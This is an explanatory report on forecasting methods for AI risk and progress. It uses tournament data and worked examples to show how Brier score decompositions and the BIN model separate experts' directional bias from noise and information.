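# Separating Directional Bias from Noise in Expert Judgments about AI Risk and Progress

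## What bias and noise mean when experts forecast AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence deal mostly with how fast AI systems will become more capable and how much harm they will do. Researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies have published such forecasts, and their estimates often differ widely. One of the wider gaps comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports a median of about 3% among 29 AI specialists and 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests.

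An eightfold gap could have several causes. One group may be biased towards seeing too much danger or too little. Or people may have only a vague feeling about so remote an event and turn it into a number more or less arbitrarily, in which case another 29 specialists might have given a different median. One group may also simply know more. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because the specialists' median was also higher for 2030 and 2050, and for a lesser catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and arbitrary numbers would not differ so consistently in one direction. But the same people answered all of these questions, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, and it doesn't show which group is wrong. Telling these explanations apart requires exact meanings for bias, noise and information, which are easiest to define for questions whose outcome is known.

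### Forecasts, outcomes and scores

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. A resolved question is a forecasting question whose outcome is known and has been judged by rules written beforehand, which can matter as much as the event. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, asks whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the panel's work, explains that "solved" means solved in the judgment of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. A solution published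 in 2026 could not turn the answer to "yes" before 2028, so a forecaster can be quite wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still score well on the 2027 question.

A base rate, the frequency with which a kind of event happens, is usually the best place to start a forecast when nothing else is known. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the XPT, demonstrated this in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly one in 50,000. Forecasters cannot do this for human extinction by AI because there are no past cases to count. Karger suggested that some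 questions fall in between, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, where a base rate exists but has become less relevant.

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, one question in a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015 was whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. It did not. A forecaster who had said 0.2 would score (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and one who had said 0.7 would score 0.49. If Serbia had become a candidate by then, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average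 across questions.

Because the error is squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 0% instead raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

### Bias, noise and discrimination

A poor Brier score does not show why the forecasts were inaccurate. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates the possible causes with a small game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. If they have no information about the tosses, the right answer is the base rate, 0.25.

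Suppose a forecaster hears the result of the first toss. After tails, two heads are impossible and the forecast is 0. After heads, it is 0.5. The forecasts now vary from round to round but still average 0.25, and the variation is information because it follows the result of the first toss. A second forecaster also says 0 and 0.5 equally often, but mistakes an unrelated toss for the first. The two lists of forecasts look the same, but the second forecaster's variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

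A third forecaster believes that the coin comes up heads 60% of the time. Without seeing either toss, this person puts the chance of two heads at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 every round, and this constant excess over the true 0.25 is bias. A forecaster can be both biased and informed. If the same person sees the first toss, the forecasts become 0 or 0.6, which are informative but still average 0.3. The table adds a forecaster who hears about two tosses, one real and one irrelevant, and trusts both.

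| What the forecaster goes by | Forecasts | Average forecast | Average when two heads come up | Average when they do not | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Base rate, with a false belief about the coin | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.200 |
| The first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| An unrelated toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
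| The first toss and an unrelated one | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.250 |

Directional bias, or lean, is error that tends the same way across many questions. In the game, a forecaster leans if their average forecast differs from the base rate. Discrimination is how much higher forecasts are for events that happen than for events that do not. The fourth and fifth columns of the table show it. Noise is variation in forecasts that has no consistent direction and is unrelated to what happens. The last forecaster in the table has no lean and discriminates as well as the one who hears only the first toss, but scores twice as badly, and worse than someone who knows nothing and says 0.25. In the terms of Satopää and colleagues, the variance of the last forecaster's answers is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 moves with the outcome and counts as information, and the other 0.125 is noise.

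Disagreement is therefore not the same as noise. If one person sees the first toss land heads and another sees the second land tails, the first person says 0.5 and the other says 0, and neither has made a mistake. Something similar may happen among AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that a quarter of its experts put the chance that AI will contribute to solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 above 81%, while another quarter put it below 30%. Across all the questions on which panelists could express their own uncertainty, differences between people made up 51% of the total variation, and each person's uncertainty made up the other 49%. The spread alone doesn't show how much of that 51% is noise and how much comes from people knowing different things.

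Applying any of these definitions requires forecasts on many questions. For a single event, Satopää and colleagues call the separation of bias from noise "difficult, arguably impossible". A forecast of 0.7 for Serbia, for example, could come from a habit of expecting change or from random error. People tend to favor the first kind of explanation and underrate random error, because they can attribute bias to character traits such as hubris or prejudice. In debates about AI, they can readily attribute disagreement to complacent generalists or alarmed specialists. Either explanation could be true, but a single pair of medians is weak evidence for it.

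Asking the same people again is another way to detect noise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated panels such as LEAP may help distinguish genuine changes of mind from random variation. They help less with a bias that a person keeps from one month to the next.

### Which way a lean points

Averaging forecast errors can reveal a directional bias only if the questions are worded so that "yes" always points to faster AI progress, or always to slower. Suppose someone who expects slow progress gives 0.3 to "Will an AI system pass this test by 2025?" and 0.7 to "Will that other test still defeat AI systems in 2025?", and AI then passes both. The errors, forecast minus outcome, are −0.7 and +0.7, which average to zero, as if the person had no bias. If the second question instead asks whether AI will pass, the forecast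 becomes 0.3 and both errors are −0.7.

Satopää and colleagues rewrote their geopolitical questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and bias meant expecting too much or too little change. Murphy and colleagues transform LEAP forecasts so that a higher value means faster AI progress. This report uses a similar convention. On questions about progress, "yes" means faster progress, and a negative bias means that AI moved faster than the forecaster expected. On questions about risk, "yes" means more harm. Some questions fit neither scale well. For example, progress could raise AI's share of electricity use because the systems do more, or lower it because engineers make them more efficient.

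The scales for AI's speed and its dangers must be kept separate, because a person can underestimate one and overestimate the other. There is evidence that bias depends on the subject as well as the person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that XPT participants expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology, so answers to AI questions alone are not enough to call someone an optimist about technology. Beliefs about speed also don't fully explain the disagreement about extinction. When the organisers asked participants to suppose that human-level AI arrives by 2070, superforecasters raised their extinction estimates but, as Hadshar's figures show, still stayed below the specialists.

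### Who the forecasters are

Domain experts are people a study's organisers choose for their professional knowledge of the subject. The term covers different populations. For the XPT, the organisers wrote to universities, companies and think tanks, asked colleagues to spread the word, and advertised. Their open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for three or four months. About 500 applied, and reviewers chose 80 after looking at their publications and work history. Karger described the resulting group to Rodriguez and Harris as "in many ways a convenience sample".

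How experts are recruited matters for bias, since people who already worry about extinction are more likely to sign up for months of arguing about it. Readers raised this point in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One quoted the tournament's report, which found that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. That guess is untested, though the organisers did not present the group as representative. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues instead sought the kind of people policymakers would consult, and its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists,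 prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy. Most of them finished a year of the intelligence community's forecasting tournament in the top 2%. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and its operator then certified them. Their advantage persisted in later rounds, so it was not just luck. But the questions were about elections, protests or the price of gold, usually months ahead. Superforecasters were not selected for knowing about AI, and a good record on such questions is limited evidence of skill at forecasting technical questions or events eighty years away.

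The leaders of AI companies are in the debate because of their position, not because a study selected them, and their forecasts come from interviews and essays. Murphy and colleagues summarise these statements as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the median expert expects. The leaders see systems that outsiders have not seen, which could give them real information, but they also have investors to attract, which could bias their forecasts. Their statements tend to lack the probabilities and exact criteria needed to compute a Brier score. Other forecasters have to decide how much weight to give them. On the Millennium Prize question, the biggest single influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that such a solution might be a year and a half away. Much of Mayland's work was judging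 whether to take the remark seriously.

### Comparing leans when nobody knows the answer

In the XPT, specialists gave clearly higher probabilities of extinction by 2100 than superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found the specialists more pessimistic generally, and most of all about AI in the long run. This difference establishes how the groups lean relative to each other, but there is no outcome yet against which to measure either group's error. The specialists may be too high or the superforecasters too low, and both groups could also be wrong in the same direction.

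Waiting for the outcome would not help much. If humanity survives the century, the 3% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecast about 0.00001, a difference too small to matter once the score from any ordinary question is added. If humanity does not survive, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Either way, this is a single event, and separating bias from noise takes many similar events, so that the noise can average out and reveal any bias.

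*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the domain as one of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Slow feedback also weakens incentives, since a small bonus payable in 2100 gives forecasters little reason to be accurate. For long-run questions, the XPT's organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. This measures how well participants understand one another's views, but may not measure how well they understand the future.

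A forecaster's record on resolved questions is the obvious proxy for the accuracy of their long-term forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-term risk.

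## Splitting a forecast score into bias, dispersion and discrimination

Someone who expects too little progress on every question but knows which advances are more likely can score about as well as someone who gets the overall pace right but misjudges which advances are more likely. So forecasters with opposite views of long-term risk may be making different mistakes even if their scores are similar. Yates (1982) showed in *External Correspondence* how to split a Brier score into terms for bias, dispersion and discrimination.

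### The covariance decomposition

Yates called the formula the covariance decomposition:

mean Brier score = variance of outcomes + (mean forecast − mean outcome)² + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

Variance is the average squared difference from the mean. Covariance here is the average of each forecast's difference from the mean forecast multiplied by its outcome's difference from the mean outcome. It is positive when higher forecasts tend to go with events that happen. The formula follows algebraically because the average squared gap between forecast and outcome equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gap, and the variance of the gap equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the outcomes minus twice their covariance.

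The variance of outcomes depends only on the share of events that happen. If six of ten do, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is also the score of someone who says 0.6 every time. Forecasters don't control this term, and ignoring it can make comparisons misleading. In an example from Yates, one diagnostician scores 0.13 on a group of patients of whom 10% have a disease, and another scores 0.23 on a group of whom 45% have it. Subtracting the variance of outcomes (0.09 and 0.2475) leaves 0.04 and −0.0175, so the second diagnostician, despite the worse raw score, did better than someone who always forecast the base rate, and the first did worse. Even adjusted scores aren't fully comparable. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events happen at different rates.

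The bias term is the squared difference between the mean forecast and the mean outcome. Squaring removes the sign, so a study of directional bias also has to report the signed difference.

The variance of forecasts is their dispersion across questions, and it worsens the score by raising it. Giving the same forecast every time would remove this variance, but it would also make the covariance between forecasts and outcomes zero. MacKay compares departures from the base rate to a gambler's stake, because they add variance and help the score only if they line up with what happens. The covariance measures that help and is the formula's term for discrimination. For yes-or-no events, it equals the variance of outcomes multiplied by the difference between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that did not.

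### Two groups with similar scores

Suppose two groups forecast whether ten AI milestones will happen, with "yes" always meaning faster progress, and six of them do. Group A gives a probability of 0.4 to each of those six and 0.2 to each of the other four. Group B gives 0.9 to each of five milestones, four of which happen, and 0.3 to each of the other five, two of which happen.

| Term | Group A | Group B |
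|---|---|---|
| Variance of outcomes | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Squared bias | (0.32 − 0.60)² = 0.0784 | (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0 |
| Variance of forecasts | 0.0096 | 0.09 |
| Minus twice the covariance | −0.096 | −0.12 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.232 | 0.21 |

Group A has a bias of −0.28, meaning that AI moved much faster than its members expected. But they never gave a milestone that failed a higher probability than one that happened. Group B has no bias, and its forecasts average 0.70 for milestones that happened and 0.45 for those that didn't, a slightly wider gap than Group A's 0.40 and 0.20. But Group B makes confident mistakes, such as its forecast of 0.9 for a milestone that never happened.

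Adding 0.28 to all of Group A's forecasts raises them to 0.68 and 0.48, which removes the bias term and cuts the score to 0.1536, well below B's. No such constant helps Group B. But nobody knows the 0.28 until the outcomes are in, and it may not suit the next ten milestones. With only ten events, a single outcome can also reverse the ranking. If one of the milestones that A put at 0.4 and B at 0.9 had failed, A's original forecasts would have scored 0.212 and B's 0.29.

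Yates also asked how much of a forecaster's variance is necessary. A forecaster achieves a given discrimination with the least variance by giving one number to every event that happens and another to every event that does not, as Group A does. Group B could have kept its averages of 0.70 and 0.45 with a variance of only 0.015, so the other 0.075 is "excess". Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, interpret excess variance as noise, but this overstates noise when people have partial knowledge. In the coin game of Satopää and colleagues, the forecaster who sees the first toss and says 0 or 0.5 uses the information perfectly. Two thirds of this person's variance still counts as excess, because the second toss sometimes prevents the event after a forecast of 0.5. For forecasters with some ability to discriminate,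 excess variance is therefore better treated as an upper bound on noise. If noise instead equals the variance of forecasts minus their covariance with outcomes, as it does in the coin game, Group B's noise is 0.03.

Group A has the opposite problem, since its forecasts vary too little. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Vieira, 2026) makes this easier to see by regrouping the terms into three penalties that are never negative. These are for bias, for imperfect correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and for a mismatch between their standard deviations. Group A's correlation is perfect, so the 0.1536 that remains after the correction is all due to mismatch. Its members sorted the milestones without error and could have forecast 1 for those that were reached and 0 for the rest. Most of Group B's score, 0.174 of 0.21, comes from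 imperfect correlation.

A perfect forecaster's answers vary exactly as much as the outcomes do, but matching that variation is a bad goal for anyone else. Group B's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.49 for the outcomes, and B would still score slightly better if its forecasts were closer together, at 0.8 and 0.4.

Yates applied the formula to forecasts of 20 college basketball games by 38 students and faculty members. Home teams won 13 of the games, so someone who always gave the home team 0.65 would have scored 0.2275. Only nine people beat that. The average forecast for the home team was about 0.51, a bias of roughly −0.14. Good forecasters differed from bad ones in discrimination rather than bias. The person with the best score (0.176) gave winning home teams a probability 28 percentage points higher, on average, than losing ones, while the person with the worst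 score (0.369) gave them one 7.5 points lower. The best forecaster's bias was −0.160, larger than the worst forecaster's −0.118.

People in the study also tended to answer close to 0.5 when they felt they knew little about the teams. How much they felt they knew had almost no relation to their accuracy. When the base rate is 0.65, answering 0.5 produces a negative bias even in a person with no opinion about home teams. Similarly, if most of the AI milestones in a set are reached, people who answered 0.5 out of ignorance could look as if they expected slow progress.

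### Murphy's decomposition and the missing direction

An older split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, is still in common use. (Murphy had no connection with the LEAP study.) *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026), for instance, applies it to language models' forecasts on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The analyst first sorts forecasts into bins, such as all the forecasts of 0.9, and then calculates:

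mean Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is again the variance of outcomes. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each bin and the share of its events that happened. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of events that happened in each bin and the share that happened overall. Both averages weight each bin by its number of forecasts.

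*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers a more intuitive reading. Reliability is how much the forecaster's score would fall if the forecasts were recalibrated, and resolution is how much lower that recalibrated score is than the score from always forecasting the base rate. Group B said 0.9 five times, and four of those milestones happened. It also said 0.3 five times, and two happened. Recalibration replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.3 with 0.4, which lowers the score from 0.21 to 0.20, so reliability is 0.01. The base rate scores 0.24, so resolution is 0.04. In Group A, every milestone given 0.4 happened and none given 0.2 did. Recalibration changes these forecasts to 1 and 0, which score zero, so reliability is 0.232 and resolution is 0.24, the highest possible value for this base rate.

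These figures show that Group A is badly calibrated, but not which way it errs. Imagine a Group C that gives 1 to the six milestones that happen and 0.76 to the other four. Its reliability is 0.231 and its resolution 0.24, practically the same as A's, but its average forecast is 0.90, so it expects far too much progress, while Group A expects far too little. The direction disappears because, as Yates showed, Murphy's reliability term equals the squared bias plus the variance of forecasts, minus twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, plus the resolution. A general lean towards slow progress is only one part of that total, and someone who sees only the total can't tell it from timidity or overconfidence.

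Resolution has no direction either. In another example from Yates, stock prices always rise when an analyst gives a 20% chance of a rise and never rise when the analyst gives 70%. The analyst's resolution is perfect, and an investor could profit by buying at 20% and selling at 70%. The covariance in Yates's formula would be negative, because the analyst gives the higher probability when prices don't rise.

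Murphy's split is still useful for deciding what is worth repairing. Zhu and Ebert, who work on checking weather forecasts, point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. However, the split requires grouping forecasts into bins, which causes trouble when there are few questions. If a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a slightly different probability, every bin holds one event, whose frequency must be 0 or 1, and resolution comes out perfect no matter how poor the forecasts are. Wider bins avoid this but require rounding the forecasts, while Yates's formula needs no bins.

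Mixed wording can hide a lean, and it also changes other terms in both splits, though not the total score. Suppose we reverse five of Group A's ten milestones, three that happened and two that did not, so that "yes" on those five means AI failed to reach the milestone. The Brier score is still 0.232, but the mean forecast and the mean outcome are now both 0.5, so the bias is zero. The variance of forecasts rises from 0.0096 to 0.042, and the covariance falls from 0.048 to 0.03. The group's opinions have not changed, but its strong lean now looks like scatter and weak discrimination.

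Merkle and Hartman faced this problem in the intelligence community's tournament, where hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects had no natural "yes" side. They calculated the terms under many labelings of the answers and averaged the results. This is reasonable for a mixture of elections, bond prices and epidemics, but on questions about AI progress it would cancel out the directional bias the analyst wants to measure.

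### Errors across people

So far each group has counted as one forecaster. When several people answer the same question, another identity applies:

average individual squared error = squared error of the average forecast + variance between people

If three people put the chance of an event at 20%, 30% and 40%, and it happens, their squared errors are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, which average 0.4967. Their average forecast is 30%, which has a squared error of 0.49. The difference of 0.0067 is the variance between the three forecasts. Since a variance is never negative, the average forecast can't score worse than the individual forecasts do on average. MacKay notes that this also holds for other scoring rules that reward honest forecasts. But averaging removes only the variance between people, which here is just over 1% of the error.

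Averaging removes a much larger share of the error when people err on both sides of the truth. If three people predict that an AI system will score 20, 30 and 40 points on a test and it scores 30, the average forecast has no error. If it scores 90, their squared errors average 3,667 and the average forecast's squared error is 3,600. The three disagree by the same amount in both cases, but in the second their forecasts are all too low, by an average of 60 points.

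Nobody can give more than 100% to an event that happens, so on any single question all forecasters miss on the same side, whether or not they are biased. People who said 20%, 30% and 40% might be making excellent forecasts about a kind of event that happens three times in ten. Bias only shows up over many questions. There, the average individual's squared error is the squared error of the average forecast plus the variance between people. The first part splits into Yates's four terms, so the variance between people is a fifth. Dispersion across questions adds to the error, but the covariance between forecasts and outcomes can offset this. Dispersion across people only adds to the average individual's error, although it may come from differences in knowledge that can benefit the average forecast.

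### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Psychologists often describe the same arithmetic in other words. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) is about judgments that should be identical, such as two doctors' diagnoses of identical patients. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the book's central equation is "mean squared error is equal to bias squared plus noise squared". Noise here is the standard deviation between people's judgments. An organisation can measure it without knowing the right answer by giving many employees the same case. Executives at one insurer expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was closer to 55%.

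Differences between AI experts are not all noise in the stricter sense, but the three types of noise in the book are still useful for describing a panel:

- Level noise is the spread between people's own averages, as when some judges give longer sentences than others in every kind of case.
- Pattern noise comes from people's different reactions to particular cases, such as a harsh judge who is easy on white-collar crime.
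- Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might judge the same case differently on another day.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies these ideas to cancer treatment, gives the relation between them: the square of total noise equals the square of level noise plus the square of pattern noise, with occasion noise as a part of pattern noise. The calculation starts from a table with a row for each judge. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, define level noise as the standard deviation of the row averages. Here is a small invented panel of AI experts:

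| Expert | Coding milestone | Mathematics milestone | Robotics milestone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Cleo | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The variance of the three averages is 0.0067, which is level noise squared. The variance between the experts on a single milestone averages 0.0111 over the three columns. The difference between the two, 0.0044, is pattern noise squared, which arises because Ben expects more progress than Ana overall but less in coding.

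This table doesn't show occasion noise because each expert answered only once. Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes grading 120 student projects twice to reduce this kind of noise. Repeated forecasts are harder to interpret than repeated grades, because news may arrive in between and give people a good reason to change their minds.

Now suppose the three experts keep the same averages over many milestones, 40% of which happen. Ana has a bias of −0.2, Ben has a bias of −0.1, and Cleo has none. The panel's average forecast is 0.3, so its bias is −0.1. The experts' squared biases average 0.0167, which is the panel's squared bias of 0.01 plus 0.0067 of level noise. An analyst who studies Ana alone will call the whole −0.2 bias. An analyst who studies the panel will call −0.1 of it the panel's bias and count the other −0.1, the gap between Ana's average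 and the panel's, as level noise. Both analysts are right, and Dhar's review likewise calls a single judge's leniency a bias and then explains level noise as arising from bias.

Whether forecast error counts as bias or noise depends on the unit of analysis, which could be one expert, a panel or a whole profession. For example, pooling the XPT's specialists and superforecasters into one panel makes the gap between their averages part of the dispersion between people, whereas treating each group as its own unit makes that gap a difference in directional bias.

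There is little evidence on which type of noise dominates among AI experts. Dhar's review reports that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise in fields such as medicine, insurance and hiring. In *Why do reviewers disagree*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway. They attributed only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable tendencies of reviewers and 24.1% to the applications. They measured disagreement as the distance between each score and the average for the same application, ignoring direction. A reviewer who is always harsh therefore counts the same as one who is always lenient, so the 3.1% does not measure level noise.

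LEAP's 51% figure for differences between people doesn't separate level noise from pattern noise either. Separating them would require many answers from the same people to questions on which a higher answer always favors the same view.

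## The model that estimates bias, information and noise together

In the coin game, an observer knows which tosses each forecaster has heard about and can separate information from noise exactly. With real forecasts, an analyst has only the probabilities and outcomes, and the excess variance in Yates's analysis gives only an upper limit on noise. Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model called BIN to estimate bias, information and noise from such data. Unlike Yates's formula, which is algebra and holds for any set of forecasts, the BIN model needs several assumptions about how people arrive at their forecasts, some of which fit AI questions badly.

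### From signals to a probability

In the model, whether an event happens depends on signals, which are all the things that push it towards happening or away from it, including things that have not occurred yet. For an AI milestone, these might include a new training method, a shortage of chips, or a company's decision to work on something else. The event happens if the sum of the signals, Z\*, is above zero. Z\* is hidden, so people can observe only whether the event happened.

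Across many events, Z\* follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean set by the base rate. If 20% of the events happen, the mean must be −0.84, so that 20% of the distribution lies above zero.

A forecaster notices some of the signals, misses others, and takes some irrelevant ones seriously. The sum of what the forecaster takes in is a second number, Z, the forecaster's reading of the situation. It also follows a normal distribution across events, and the three components come from comparing it with Z\*:

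bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Bias is positive when the forecaster tends to overestimate the chance of the event and negative when they tend to underestimate it. Information ranges from 0 to 1, and a forecaster at 1 would know everything that bears on the event, including what has yet to happen. Noise is on the same scale and also starts at 0, but it has no upper limit. The guide to BINtools, the software that accompanies the model, describes a noise of 1 as very high because the forecaster would be using as many irrelevant signals as there are relevant ones in existence.

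The last step turns the reading into a probability. Consider a forecaster with no bias, no noise, and information γ. Once this person has a reading, what remains unknown about Z\* is a bell curve centered on Z with a variance of 1 − γ. The chance that Z\* is above zero is therefore

forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) that lies below x. Suppose the base rate is 20% and the forecaster's information is 0.32. An average reading of −0.84 gives a forecast of 15%, a reading of 0 gives 50%, and a reading of 0.5 gives 73%. With information of 0.6 the same reading of 0.5 would give 79%, because less is left unknown.

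### Forecasters who don't know their own errors

Satopää and colleagues apply the same formula to people who are biased and noisy, which assumes that these people believe they are neither. The method needs this assumption because an analyst could not detect bias or noise that forecasters had perfectly corrected. A forecaster who knew that their readings ran 0.36 too high would subtract 0.36, and one who knew that much of a reading was irrelevant would pull it back towards the base rate. If someone with information of 0.32 and noise of 1.02 corrected perfectly, their forecasts would have the same distribution as those of a person with no noise and information of 0.32² / (0.32 + 1.02) = 0.076.

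The argument for the assumption is that people who want a low Brier score will remove any error they know about, so any remaining error must be unknown to them. This is reasonable for a tournament with scores and rankings, but less obviously true of researchers filling in a survey, who may know their estimate is a guess and still give it.

In practice, the model detects noise when forecasts stray further from the base rate than their connection with the outcomes justifies. Its estimates for AI experts would therefore depend on how cautious they are. An expert whose private impressions swing from week to week, but who distrusts them and stays close to the base rate, would look poorly informed rather than noisy.

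### Why the model uses the probit scale

The BIN model measures bias, information and noise on the probit scale. The probit of a probability is the point on the standard bell curve that has that probability below it, so it is 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84%, 2 for about 98%, and −1 for about 16%. The model uses this scale because probabilities have a floor and a ceiling, which make the spread of forecasts depend on their average. Forecasts that average 50% can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, but forecasts that average 95% can have one of at most 0.22. On the probability scale, a strongly biased group would therefore seem to have little noise because its forecasts had little room to vary. The probit scale has no limits, so raising every value by the same amount changes the mean without changing the variance, and adding noise changes the variance without changing the mean. However, forecasts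 of exactly 0 or 1 become infinite on this scale, so Satopää and colleagues had to replace them with 0.0001 and 0.9999.

The probit scale also spreads out small probabilities. The XPT medians for extinction by AI, 0.38% and 3%, have probits of −2.67 and −1.88. These are as far apart as the probits of 50% and 79%.

Bias on this scale differs from the bias in Yates's formula because noise that averages zero in probits still moves the average *probability* towards 50%. If 20% of events happen, forecasters with a BIN bias of zero and a noise of 1 will give an average forecast of about 28%, which is a bias of +8 percentage points in Yates's formula. If 80% of events happen, the same forecasters will average about 72%, a bias of −8 points. So when AI reaches most of the milestones on a list, forecasters can appear to expect slow progress in Yates's terms even if the BIN model shows only noise.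 On a list of milestones that AI mostly failed to reach, a real lean towards slow progress should persist, but the effect of noise would change sign.

### Fitting the model and sharing out the gain

The model gives each group one value for bias, one for information and one for noise. The Bayesian fitting starts by treating all possible values as equally likely, then works out which ones are plausible given the forecasts and outcomes. It produces an average and a 95% credible interval for each component. The interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

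Satopää and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 questions each, with known true values. The typical error (root mean square) was always below 0.14 and mostly well below 0.05. They also ran a small experiment in which people predicted how computer programs would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Some people saw about twice as many earlier rounds as the control group. For others, the researchers falsified a few moves at random, or changed some moves from cooperation to defection. The model's estimates reflected these changes as differences in information, noise and bias, so it seems to measure what those labels describe, at least in a simple setting.

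The model implies an expected Brier score for each group, given the base rate and the three components. To find out how much of the difference between two groups comes from noise, an analyst could replace one group's noise with the other's and see how the score changes. The result depends on whether the analyst replaces noise before or after the other components. In an example from the paper, neither group is biased. One group knows nothing and is so noisy that it answers 0 or 1 at random, which gives a Brier score of 0.5. The other is perfectly informed, has no noise, and scores 0. If the analyst improves the noisy group's information first, the score stays at 0.5 because the answers are still random, and removing the noise then lowers it to 0. If the analyst removes the noise first, the group falls back on the base rate of 50% and scores 0.25, and improving its information then removes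 the remaining 0.25.

Satopää and colleagues settle this with Shapley values, which are used in cooperative game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders (six for three components). In the example, the share for noise is (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375 and the share for information is (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125. The shares always add up to the total gain.

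### Untrained individuals and superforecasters

The main application uses forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose thousands of volunteers took part in the intelligence community's tournament. Satopää and colleagues selected yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days and took each person's forecast as it stood 30 days before the outcome. The widest comparison is between superforecasters and people who worked alone without training, on 140 questions.

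| Component | Untrained individuals (95% interval) | Superforecasters (95% interval) | Contribution to the gain, as a share of the untrained group's modeled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 (0.14 to 0.60) | −0.09 (−0.30 to 0.12) | 15.0% |
| Information | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.41) | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.67) | 8.1% |
| Noise | 1.02 (0.78 to 1.32) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.48) | 23.5% |

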